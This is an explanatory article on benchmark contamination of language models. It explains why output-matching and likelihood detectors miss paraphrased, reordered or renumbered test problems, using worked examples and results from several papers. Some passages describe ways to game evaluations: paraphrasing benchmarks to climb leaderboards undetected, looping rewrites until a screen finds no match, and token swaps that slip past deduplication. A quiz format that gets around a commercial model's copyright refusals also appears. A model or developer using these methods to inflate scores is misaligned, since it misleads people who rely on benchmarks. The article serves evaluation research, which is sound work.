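# Why output-matching contamination detectors fail on paraphrased or restructured benchmark problems

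## What is benchmark contamination, and what is a rewritten copy?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. For example, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems, and HumanEval is a set of unfinished pieces of code for the model to complete. Each problem is called a test item, and the usual score is the percentage of items the model gets right. Most well-known benchmarks are public so that anyone can repeat a measurement, but this also puts the problems on the web, where developers of language models gather much of their training text.

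Benchmark contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It matters because people usually want a benchmark to show how a model would do on other, similar problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of problems of some kind, and its training data included 20 of a benchmark's 100 problems with their answers. If the model gets all 20 right from memory and 60 percent of the other 80, it scores 68 percent on the benchmark, while its generalized accuracy is still 60 percent.

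*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier work by Magar and Schwartz, who distinguished memorisation (the model has stored the item) from exploitation (the stored item changes the answer) and found that memorisation can occur without exploitation. Contamination is a fact about the training data, so finding it is not enough to determine how far a score is off.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. It lists contamination among the things to check when choosing a benchmark and recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. It is too late to do this for a benchmark that is already public, such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Eighteen months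 later, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI judged the set increasingly contaminated, also found faults in its tests, and recommended a different benchmark.

### How copies get into training data

The simplest way for contamination to occur is for a crawler to collect a web page that reproduces the benchmark. This puts a verbatim copy, the test problem in its published wording, into the training data. A rewritten copy is a test problem that appears in training data with different wording or in a different order but poses the same task and has the same answer. Other names for it in the literature are variant, paraphrase, rephrased sample and semantic duplicate, and contamination by such copies is called soft or evasive contamination.

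Rewritten copies can enter training data deliberately or by accident. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a publisher who paraphrases a benchmark to climb a leaderboard without getting caught. It also describes accidental cases, in which a developer trains on text written by another language model, some of which closely mirrors benchmark problems, or a crawl picks up online discussions where people restate the questions. Developers also have models rewrite existing training problems to get more of them (data augmentation), which can also produce copies of test items.

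In a well-documented early case of accidental contamination, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, 2023) found rewritten copies of 12.8 percent of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a set of coding exercises generated by GPT-3.5. They also found overlap with 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval in RedPajama and StarCoder-Data, two large collections of crawled text and code.

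In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent and much deeper search, using the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all of the data from the later training stages and a 1 percent sample of the general text, about 260 gigabytes in total. The Olmo team had already filtered this data for benchmark problems, but one dataset still contained at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, an error the team has since fixed. Rewritten copies were far more common. The search found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and for 75.9 percent of the problems in a set from the programming contest site Codeforces.

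Those last figures don't prove misconduct, because a rewritten copy can arise without anyone copying the benchmark. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its match in the training data does the same task with recursion where the benchmark's solution uses a stack. Programmers write that function all the time, so nobody could tell from the training data whether this one was copied. It makes little difference to the score, since the model has practised the task either way. Spiesberger and colleagues put the natural rate of such copies at only about 4 training items in 10,000.

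### Tokens, samples and access

Take a small word problem: "A baker packs 96 rolls into 8 equal boxes. How many rolls are in each box?" The answer is 12.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "How many rolls are in each" it might give "box" a probability of 0.9 and "bag" 0.02. Greedy output takes the most probable token at every step, here "box". Sampled output draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "bag" would turn up about once in fifty tries. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance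 because of how a provider batches requests.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The baker problem has 16 words, so it contains fourteen 3-grams ("A baker packs", "baker packs 96" and so on) and four 13-grams. Developers use the length of a shared run to decide what counts as a copy. OpenAI's GPT-3 team treated a shared 13-gram as contamination, and its GPT-4 team used a shared run of 50 characters.

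Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text (pretraining), then on smaller, more selected data (fine-tuning). Contamination can enter at either stage. Most experimenters create it through fine-tuning because retraining a large model from scratch costs too much. They fine-tune an existing model on copies of known test problems and check whether a detector identifies the contamination. In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways, with one pass over the data that updated all of the model's parameters, and with ten passes using LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters. Ten passes over a dataset of rewritten test problems is much heavier exposure than 4 items in 10,000. Liang and colleagues caution that copies in real pretraining data may come from more varied sources and behave differently.

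Researchers usually report the results of such experiments as an AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random contaminated item a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose a detector gives three contaminated problems the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean problems 0.5 and 0.2. The contaminated problem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one contaminated and one clean problem, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score clean problems higher than contaminated ones.

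The methods a tester can use to detect contamination depend on how much access the tester has. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) sorts them into white-box methods, which need the training data or the model's internals; gray-box methods, which need partial information such as token probabilities; and black-box methods, which need only the text the model writes. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on contamination in models that write code, instead separates methods that search the training data from those that infer contamination from the model's behaviour. The three-way division is more useful for the problem of rewriting because it distinguishes between kinds of outside access. An outsider can read the probability of every token in a test problem if the model is open-weight, but may get only answers from a commercial model behind an interface. Braun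 also notes that the training data for most released models is not public. Much of the appeal of tests that compare a model's output with the published text is that they require so little access.

### Four ways to rewrite a problem

To test detectors, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite problems from two benchmarks, Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions across many fields). They name four kinds of rewrite. Entity substitution replaces people, objects and variable names with others of the same type. Scenario transformation moves the problem to a new setting but keeps its logical constraints. Narrative restructuring rearranges the sentences or turns a step-by-step text into a paragraph. Numerical rewriting changes the numbers while keeping the problem solvable, and recomputes the solution.

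The baker problem can go through all of them:

| Version | Text | Answer | Kind of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker packs 96 rolls into 8 equal boxes. How many rolls are in each box? | 12 | none |
| Renamed | A tailor packs 96 socks into 8 equal bags. How many socks are in each bag? | 12 | entity substitution |
| Reordered | How many rolls are in each box if a baker packs 96 rolls into 8 equal boxes? | 12 | narrative restructuring |
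| Retold | Eight identical crates hold all 96 bolts a mechanic owns. Find the number of bolts per crate. | 12 | new scenario, new entities and new sentence structure |
| Renumbered | A baker packs 90 rolls into 6 equal boxes. How many rolls are in each box? | 15 | numerical rewriting |

The renumbered version looks most like the original but, unlike the other versions, has a different answer. A model that has memorised "12" from the tailor or mechanic problem has the right answer for the baker, whereas one that has memorised "15" from the renumbered version has the wrong answer and benefits only if it also learned the method. New numbers usually change the answer, though not always, since 48 rolls in 4 boxes would still give 12. A renumbered problem is therefore not a rewritten copy as defined above, and it deserves separate treatment.

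Liang and colleagues do not distinguish the two. They define a variant as any transformation of a test problem that preserves its "core informational content", or v = τ(x) with f(v) = f(x), where x is the test problem, τ the transformation and f a function that extracts the content. Numerical rewriting satisfies this definition only if the numbers are not part of the content, and in one of their own examples the new numbers change the answer. The original gives five real numbers that sum to 8 and whose squares sum to 16, and asks for the largest possible value of one of them, e. The other four sum to 8 − e and their squares sum to 16 − e². The square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so (8 − e)² ≤ 4(16 − e²), and e can be at most 16/5. In the variant the totals are 10 and 20, and the same step gives 5(e − 2)² ≤ 0, so e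 must be 2. The variant is also degenerate, because all five numbers must equal 2.

That paper's labels do not separate the cases either. Its table of examples marks this problem as having no numerical rewriting, but marks another, in which "16 students" merely became "sixteen participants", as numerically rewritten. A detection rate from this dataset may therefore mix copies that reveal the answer with copies that reveal at most the method.

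Lan and colleagues, by contrast, count a rewritten problem as evasive contamination only if its answer stays the same. In their example, a stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick at 80 pages to the inch, which makes 160 pages per book, and the paraphrase about a "pile of tomes" has the same answer. When they change the numbers to 15 inches, 90 pages and 5 notebooks, the answer becomes 270, and they use this version as the clean control for measuring contamination. Changing a problem's numbers therefore produces contaminated training data in one paper and the uncontaminated baseline in another. Both uses are defensible, but anyone comparing the results has to know which definition each paper uses.

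Other definitions are even broader. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. This includes more general problems and, on a natural reading, the same problem with different numbers. Yang and colleagues include translations, such as from English into Chinese or from Python into C. They also define a rephrased sample partly by how hard it is to detect, so their samples cannot be used to estimate how often a search would miss ordinary, unplanned rewriting.

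### Which wording was in training, and which is in the test?

Papers on rewriting also use one name for two different experiments. In the first, the developer trains on a rewrite (the tailor's socks) and the benchmark contains the published original (the baker's rolls). People who read leaderboards worry about this case. In the second, the developer trains on the original and a tester then gives the model the rewrite.

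Lan and colleagues train on originals and test on paraphrases in one experiment, do the reverse in another, and say so. In their "flipped experiment" they used two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, whose developers state that they trained them on the published training problems of the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. They had GPT-4o paraphrase those problems, keeping every number, and probed the models with the paraphrases. Later in the paper they fine-tuned models on six paraphrased versions of half of a benchmark and tested them on the original wording. Liang and colleagues train on variants and test on originals throughout. But when they explain why probability-based tests miss the problem about five numbers, they write that the model has seen the version with 8 and not the version with 10, which is the reverse of what they did.

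The two directions seem less symmetric than Lan and colleagues claim. In the flipped experiment, the training data contains the published wording, so a tester who went back to that wording could still find a match. When the training data contains only a rewrite, the tester does not know its wording and can probe only with the published text. Failure in the flipped experiment shows that a detector is sensitive to the prompt's wording, which is weaker evidence about whether it can find a rewritten copy. The flipped design does have the advantage of using models as their developers trained them, whereas experiments in the other direction nearly always rely on contamination that the experimenters planted.

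## How do detectors infer exposure from matching text?

Most contamination detectors rely on the same inference. A tester finds text that closely matches a published benchmark, judges that the match would be very unlikely if the model had never trained on the benchmark, and concludes that the model trained on it. The methods differ in where the tester looks for the match and how much of the model or its data the tester needs to see.

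| Method | What the tester compares | Usual score | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap screen | Training documents with the test problem | Shared runs of 8 to 13 words | Training data |
| Completion test | The model's continuation with the rest of the problem | Exact match or ROUGE-L | Output text |
| Option test | The model's guess or choice with the published wording | Share of correct guesses | Output text |
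| CDD | The model's sampled answers with its most likely answer | Share of near-identical samples | Output text |
| Likelihood detector | The probability of the problem's exact tokens with a threshold or baseline | Perplexity, Min-K% | Token probabilities |

Researchers proposed most of these methods between 2020 and 2024. The methods work only on verbatim copies, and even then the model usually has to have seen the text several times.

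### Searching the training data

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used a text-overlap screen both to clean the training data and to audit it afterwards. To clean the data, they put all words in lower case, removed punctuation and searched for 13-word runs that a training document shared with any benchmark in the paper. They cut out each match together with a 200-character window around it, threw away leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and dropped a document entirely if the cuts left more than ten pieces. An earlier version deleted the whole document after a single match, which could remove an entire book because a benchmark passage quoted one line of it.

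They also ignored any 13-word sequence that appeared in more than ten training documents, since most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. In principle, this rule also excludes matches to a test problem that more than ten websites have copied.

For each benchmark, the audit used a run length N equal to the 5th-percentile length of its problems in words, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 13 except for some synthetic word puzzles. A test item counted as "dirty" if it shared even one run of N words with any training document. The audit then compared the model's score on the clean items with its score on all items. A clean score more than 1 or 2 percent lower suggested that the model had benefited from the copies. The audit also found that a bug had made the cleaning step fail on long documents such as books, but retraining the model would have cost too much.

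A shared run of text shows that part of a benchmark item is in the training data, but it may not be the part that matters. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the screen marked 94 percent of the items as dirty. Yet every matching document contained only the passage that the questions are about, which the test supplies anyway, and none of the questions or answers.

Whether a detector flags a test item also depends on its matching rule. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule Google used for PaLM, which flagged an item if at least 70 percent of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. Suppose a web page reproduces only the opening sentence of the baker problem, "A baker packs 96 rolls into 8 equal boxes." The page shares two of the problem's nine 8-grams and none of its four 13-grams. A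 rule that flags any shared 8-gram catches the page, while the 13-gram rule and the PaLM rule miss it.

A tester who has the training data can check directly whether it contains the shared text, and needs hardly any further assumption. The obstacle is getting the data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detection and listed each method's assumptions. They also checked the top ten models on one public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that the developers had not disclosed the training data for any of them.

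### Completion tests

A tester who can't see the training data can try to get the model to reproduce benchmark text. In a completion test, the tester gives the model the beginning of a test item and compares its output with the published ending. The test relies on the assumption, formalized by Fu and colleagues, that the model's greedy output reproduces the ending if and only if the item was in its training data.

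Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, introduced a version called guided instruction. They give the model the name of the dataset, the split (training, validation or test) and the opening part of an item with its label, then ask it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. One item came from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether one sentence follows from the other. Given a first sentence about a dog that chased a cat up a tree, GPT-4 produced the published second sentence word for word: "The cat waited at the top." With a control prompt that left out the dataset and the split, GPT-4 wrote a longer sentence with much the same meaning.

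Completions are often close to the published text without being identical, so testers usually measure closeness with ROUGE-L. This metric uses the longest common subsequence of the two texts, which is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the published text has m words, the model's text has n and their longest common subsequence has L, then recall is L/m and precision is L/n. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2L/(m + n).

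Suppose the tester shows a model "A baker packs 96 rolls into" and the model continues "8 boxes. How many rolls go in each box?" The published ending has 10 words and the model's has 9. The two endings share eight words in the same order (8, boxes, how, many, rolls, in, each, box), so the score is 16/19, or about 0.84.

Golchin and Surdeanu tried two rules for deciding whether a whole split was contaminated, both based on ten randomly chosen items. For the first, they scored the completions with ROUGE-L or with BLEURT, a trained model that rates similarity of meaning. They flagged the split if the average score was significantly higher when the prompt named the dataset than when it didn't. For the second, they had GPT-4 judge the completions and flagged the split if there was at least one exact match or at least two near-exact matches.

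The GPT-4 rule agreed with two human experts on all 14 splits when the model under test was GPT-4, and on 13 of 14 when it was GPT-3.5. The statistical rule with ROUGE-L agreed with them on 13 and 7 splits, respectively. But the experts had no access to the training data either. They judged completions by the same standard of one exact or two near-exact matches, so the paper's accuracy of 92 to 100 percent measures how well GPT-4 recognises a match and is much weaker evidence of how reliably a match indicates contamination.

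In a small experiment with planted contamination, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, with the dataset and split names attached. The model then reproduced at least one item exactly from each dataset. In 2023 they considered even one exact match a "robust and undeniable indicator of contamination". Attaching the names made the test easier, because naming a dataset in a prompt doesn't help a model reproduce its items if the training text never linked them to that name.

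Plain prefix completion leaves the benchmark's name out of the prompt. Lan and colleagues gave a model the first 40 percent of each question, sampled 16 completions and kept the one with the highest ROUGE-L score. They also checked whether any of the 16 reached the right answer, which is hard to do by reasoning when more than half of the question is missing. Qwen2.5-Math did so on 39.8 percent of the GSM8K items it was given in their original wording.

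Another variant, for multiple-choice benchmarks, measures how much of the published list of answer options a model writes when given only the question. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) call this score n-gram accuracy in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They measured it before and after training two open models on verbatim test sets. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, it rose from 10 to 73 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 9 to 71 percent for Qwen1.5 7B.

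Those are large jumps, but Yao and colleagues could see them only because they also had the model from before the training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen's score rose from 22 to 33 percent. A tester usually has only the contaminated model and would have trouble telling how much of the 33 percent came from contamination.

### Option tests

A capable model can often work out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but guessing the wrong answers that the benchmark's writers listed with it is much harder. Deng and colleagues used this difference to design Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing). The tester blanks out one wrong option, shows the model the question and the remaining options, tells it which one is correct, and asks for the missing text. The score is the share of exact matches, sometimes with ROUGE-L as a less strict measure. A second version of the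 test blanks out a key word in the question instead, such as "fortune" in "Where did fortune cookies originate?"

The assumption is that so many wrong options are possible that only a model with prior exposure would produce the published one. Because this clearly fails for some questions, Deng and colleagues dropped those with yes-or-no options or mathematical symbols, and those in which any two options had a ROUGE-L above 0.65, since one option would then give away another. On the remaining MMLU questions, ChatGPT guessed the exact missing option 52 percent of the time and GPT-4 57 percent. After they fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set itself, its rate came close to 100 percent.

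In 2023 these looked like strong signs that MMLU was in both models' training data, and they may have been. The paper's showcase example is less convincing. The question asks which of four options is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States, and the correct answer is China. ChatGPT filled in the missing option as "Drug traffickers", which a well-read person could also have guessed.

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the model has to understand an unusual request. Deng and colleagues found that most of the other open models they tested gave the correct answer when asked for the missing wrong one, regardless of how the instruction was phrased. Yao and colleagues ran a similar test, with GPT-4o judging whether the guess had the same meaning as the hidden option. After Llama 3 8B had trained on MMLU word for word and scored 98 percent on the benchmark, it guessed the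 hidden option only 5 percent of the time, down from 8 percent before training. The same model reproduced 73 percent of the option text when it only had to continue from the question, so it had memorized much of the text that the guessing prompt failed to elicit.

Testers still use TS-Guessing, but their rules differ. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version for models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model sees only the options before the blank. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses a looser threshold, counting an MMLU question as contaminated if the guess shares at least half of its tokens with the hidden option or if the model restores a blanked-out word exactly. The paper gives a chance rate of about zero for matching an option exactly, but a question can be flagged on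 a partial match, which is easier to get by luck. If the hidden option were "88 rolls" and each word were one token, a guess of "10 rolls" would pass.

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests whether a model can recognize a test item, instead of having it guess. GPT-4 first writes altered versions of each item, swapping words for synonyms while keeping the sentence structure and meaning. For the baker problem, an altered version might begin "A baker places 96 buns into 8 identical boxes". The model being tested then gets the original, three altered versions and "none of the provided options", and has to pick the one that appears in the dataset. It answers with a single letter, which gets around the filters that stop commercial models from reciting copyrighted text. Golchin and Surdeanu had run into this problem earlier, when GPT-4 would not recite the opening items of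 any of the 14 splits they asked for.

Language models tend to favour certain answer positions whatever the content, so the quiz has several steps:

1. The tester runs a quiz in which options A to D are all altered versions, and counts how often the model picks each position.
2. Any of these positions that the model picks less often than one time in five counts as non-preferred.
3. The tester places the original in each non-preferred position in turn and runs the quiz again.
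4. The highest share of correct picks becomes the upper estimate of contamination.
5. The lower estimate corrects for chance with κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of correct picks and pₑ is how often the model chose that position when the original was absent.

Suppose a model picks position B in 10 of 100 questions when the original is absent, and in 46 when the original is in that position. The upper estimate is 46 percent and the lower is (0.46 − 0.10)/0.90, or 40 percent.

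Golchin and Surdeanu explicitly assume that a model that met an item verbatim in training can recognise it among altered versions. By design, therefore, choosing a paraphrase counts as a wrong answer. The estimate also assumes that a model without exposure has no reason to prefer the original. The correction accounts for a preference for certain answer positions but not for natural wording, because the quiz that measures the bias never includes the original. If GPT-4's synonyms read a little awkwardly, a model might pick the original for that reason alone. Fu and colleagues note that a model can also pick the right option by accident, so testers generally use selection tests to judge whole datasets rather than single items.

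### CDD: comparing the model's answers with one another

*Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) bases its detector, CDD, on the idea that a model which works out a solution will word it differently each time. If the model's sampled solutions are nearly identical, it is probably reciting memorized text. The tester gives the model a test problem, collects one greedy output, s₀, and 50 outputs sampled at temperature 0.8, and measures how far each sample is from s₀.

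The measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. CDD counts edits in tokens. For two token sequences a and b, write tail(a) for everything after the first token of a. Then:

- ED(a, b) is the length of a if b is empty, and the length of b if a is empty.
- ED(a, b) = ED(tail(a), tail(b)) if a and b begin with the same token.
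- Otherwise, ED(a, b) = 1 + the smallest of ED(tail(a), b), ED(a, tail(b)) and ED(tail(a), tail(b)).

If each word or symbol is one token, the edit distance between "96 / 8 = 12" and "96 divided by 8 is 12" is 3. Turning the first into the second takes at least three edits: replacing "/" with "divided", inserting "by" and replacing "=" with "is". Edit distance measures only wording, so it counts these differences even though the two lines mean the same thing.

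The score, called the peak, is the share of samples that lie close to the greedy output:

Peak = (number of samples sᵢ with ED(sᵢ, s₀) ≤ α · l) / (number of samples)

Here l is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens, and α is the fraction of l by which a sample may differ from the greedy output and still count as close. The problem counts as contaminated if the peak exceeds a threshold ξ. The defaults are α = 0.05 and ξ = 0.01, so a close sample may differ from the greedy output by at most 5 tokens when the outputs are 100 tokens or longer.

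Suppose the tester draws five samples for the baker problem and the longest has 60 tokens. The limit is 0.05 × 60 = 3 edits. If the five distances are 0, 2, 3, 14 and 27, three of the five samples lie within the limit, so the peak is 0.6 and the problem counts as contaminated. If the distances are 9, 14, 18, 22 and 31, the peak is 0 and the problem counts as clean.

If one of 50 samples falls within the limit, the peak is 0.02, which exceeds the default threshold of 0.01, so a single near-copy is enough to flag a problem. Dong and colleagues used far stricter settings when they applied CDD to ChatGPT. With α = 0 and ξ = 0.2, more than ten of the 50 samples had to match the greedy output exactly.

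CDD compares the model's outputs only with one another, not with the benchmark's reference answer or any training text. Dong and colleagues first measured the distance from each sample to the reference answer, but they dropped that version because the training data might contain a different solution to the same problem, which the model would recite instead. CDD uses the greedy output as a stand-in for whatever the model may have memorised. They therefore expected it to catch variants of test problems as well as verbatim copies. In 2024 they reported that only CDD remained robust on variants, but later experiments put this in doubt.

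Dong and colleagues argue from probability that near-identical samples point to memorisation. If a model gives each token of its answer a probability of 0.95 on average, the chance that a sample repeats the same 100 tokens is roughly 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The argument depends heavily on the length of the answer and the model's confidence. The chance rises to 0.60 for a 10-token answer, and to 0.37 for 100 tokens at a probability of 0.99. Short or routine answers will therefore look memorised even when they are not. Fu and colleagues warn of false positives on multiple-choice questions for this reason, and Lan and colleagues make a similar point about code, where strict syntax leaves little room for variation. Lan and colleagues also expect false negatives in newer models, because some kinds of reinforcement learning reward varied reasoning.

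Dong and colleagues tested CDD on 2,224 detection tasks. They created the tasks by fine-tuning four models of about 7 billion parameters on original or altered versions of HumanEval or GSM8K, with up to 20 passes over the data. CDD reached an AUC of 0.76 on code and 0.85 on mathematics, compared with 0.57 and 0.70 for the best of the other methods.

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested when those outputs become near-identical. He fine-tuned small models of 70 to 410 million parameters on training sets that contained test problems verbatim, repeated 1, 5 or 10 times, and chose the threshold ξ that gave CDD its best result. In the largest model, with three passes over the data and LoRA updating about 6 percent of the parameters, CDD's accuracy on GSM8K was 50 percent (chance) with one copy, 59 percent with five and 92 percent with ten. When LoRA updated only 0.2 percent of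 the parameters, CDD stayed at chance even with ten copies. The model had learned the format of the solutions, including step-by-step arithmetic, but still worded them differently from sample to sample.

CDD misses even a verbatim copy until the model has memorised it well enough to recite it. These models are tiny by current standards. Larger models memorise more readily, so CDD probably starts to work earlier on them.

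### Likelihood detectors

Likelihood detectors infer exposure from the probabilities a model gives to a text's tokens, which can show familiarity even when the model doesn't recite the text. The simplest score is perplexity, exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ), where pₜ is the probability of the t-th of the text's T tokens. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the exact wording. For example, if a five-token text has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.02, its perplexity is 3.2. If training on the text raises the last probability to 0.4, the perplexity falls to 1.8. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) defines Min-K% as the average log-probability of the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. With K = 20, the example has one such token, and its log-probability rises from −3.9 to −0.9. Min-K%++, which Liang and colleagues use as a baseline, first rescales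 each token's log-probability by the mean and standard deviation over the whole vocabulary at that position, so the score reflects how likely each token is relative to its alternatives.

All three scores need a threshold or a baseline, because some texts are easier to predict than others. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) compared benchmarks with Wikipedia articles that the models had probably trained on and with articles from June and July 2023, which were too new for the models to have trained on. Fu and colleagues cite later work that questions such comparisons, since old and new articles also differ in the events they describe. Like the output-matching tests, these scores depend on exact wording, because the tester measures only the probability of the published tokens.

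Perplexity, a measure of likelihood, can be more sensitive than CDD to verbatim copies. In the same LoRA setting where CDD went from 50 to 92 percent, Sela found that perplexity identified 75 percent of items correctly after one copy and all of them after five. Perplexity beat chance in 26 of 27 combinations of benchmark, training method and number of copies, while CDD did so in 7. Dong and colleagues had found the reverse, with perplexity close to guessing on code. Differences in set-up may explain the conflicting results. Dong and colleagues pooled items from several models and training recipes, included altered copies, and measured the perplexity of the answer, while Sela tested one model at a time on verbatim copies and measured the perplexity of the question.

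Both papers planted the test items through fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues also tested ordinary pretraining data, using up to 1,000 texts from a model's training set and as many held-out texts from the same source. They tried perplexity and Min-K%, as well as measures of how many tokens the model would have predicted correctly and how varied its next-token predictions were. These cover the assumptions behind likelihood detectors, completion tests and CDD. On the pretraining data of Pythia and OLMo 2, the AUC was close to 0.5 for nearly all of them. On fine-tuning data, the AUC varied widely and reached 0.99 for perplexity on one medical dataset. Fu and colleagues suspect that because a model sees most pretraining texts only once or twice among billions of others, it learns what such texts are generally like and retains little of any particular one.

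## Why does rewriting a problem break the match?

Training on a text makes a language model assign higher probability to that text's tokens. If the training data contains the tailor version of the baker problem, "socks" becomes more probable after "A tailor packs 96", and "12" becomes more probable after the tailor's question. The model may also learn the more general fact that 96 things shared equally among 8 containers gives 12 in each. That helps it solve the published baker problem, even though the training data doesn't contain that problem's exact words.

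Training a model on a rewritten question v and its answer y raises P(v), the probability of the rewrite's wording, and P(y | v), the probability of the answer given the rewrite. The benchmark score depends on P(y | x), the probability of the same answer given the published question x. Detectors that look for the published wording depend on P(x), or on the probability of the second half of x given the first half. These detectors therefore work only if the increase in P(v) carries over to P(x), but the score can rise without that, as long as the increase in P(y | v) carries over to P(y | x).

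Translation is a good test of this because a translated problem shares very few words with the original. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for 36 passes on a Spanish translation of MMLU, then tested it in English. Its score rose from 64 to 81 percent. But when given only an English question, it reproduced 2 percent of the published option text, down from 10 percent before the training. The detector's score fell when contamination should have raised it, probably because so much training on Spanish text made the English wording less likely. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the model holds the knowledge separately from any language and uses each language as an interface to it.

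Lighter edits do let some familiarity with the words carry over. In an experiment by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained for one pass on books that contained planted sequences of 100 tokens. Each sequence appeared once in its reference form and nine more times with some tokens swapped for others. A likelihood test on the reference form could then tell planted sequences from new ones with these AUCs:

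| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy, nine with 4 tokens swapped | 0.87 |
| One exact copy, nine with 32 tokens swapped | 0.68 |
| One exact copy only | 0.59 |

The nine altered copies added to the model's memory of the reference text even though about a third of their tokens had been changed. The tailor version also changes about a third of the baker problem's words (5 of 16), so a likelihood detector might pick up a faint trace of it. But the swaps left all other tokens in their original order, so the experiment isn't evidence about reordered or retold problems.

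### How much wording do the rewrites share?

The table shows how much each version of the baker problem overlaps with the 16-word original, ignoring case and punctuation.

| Version | Answer | Words | Longest shared run | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed (tailor) | 12 | 16 | 3 | 11 | 22/32 = 0.69 |
| Reordered | 12 | 17 | 9 | 9 | 18/33 = 0.55 |
| Retold (mechanic) | 12 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 2/33 = 0.06 |
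| Renumbered | 15 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 28/32 = 0.88 |

The tailor version keeps most of the sentence, but the new nouns break it into short pieces such as "into 8 equal" and "are in each". The reordered version keeps the opening clause intact, from "a baker" to "boxes". The mechanic version replaces "8" with "eight" and shares only the words "a" and "96" with the original. Those two words come in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence is one word.

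An 8-gram screen catches the reordered version but misses the renamed and retold ones. A 13-gram screen and the PaLM rule miss all three.

The two measures can also rank rewrites differently. Moving a clause leaves long runs intact but shortens the common subsequence, since words that have swapped places can't both be part of it. Changing a noun here and there breaks up the long runs but barely shortens the common subsequence. A developer who makes both kinds of change, as in the mechanic version, defeats both measures.

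The renumbered problem has the highest ROUGE-L score and ties for the longest run, although it is the only version with a different answer. The other three versions reveal the original answer but have lower ROUGE-L scores. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to which training texts can inflate a benchmark score.

The same thing happens in real data. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test problem about a man called Emil with the same structure as a training problem about a woman called Diane. In each, the person will at some future age be half as old as one relative or acquaintance and twice as old as another, and the solver must find those two people's combined current age. Emil's answer is 50 and Diane's is 47. The problems share the eight-word run "what is the sum of the ages of", so an 8-gram screen flags the pair. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such a pair should count as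 contamination.

Their rewriting procedure shows how easily a developer can get past a screen. It has a language model rephrase a problem, runs a detector on the result, and tries again if the detector finds a match. This makes a score of zero almost automatic, and their 10-gram screen did score zero on the rephrased problems.

Small edits can also break up exact runs without greatly weakening the model's memory of the text. Shilov and colleagues found that four evenly spaced swaps per 100 tokens were enough to get their sequences past software that deletes duplicated runs of 50 tokens or more. Four randomly placed swaps lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87, and spacing the swaps evenly made little difference.

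### What each detector would find

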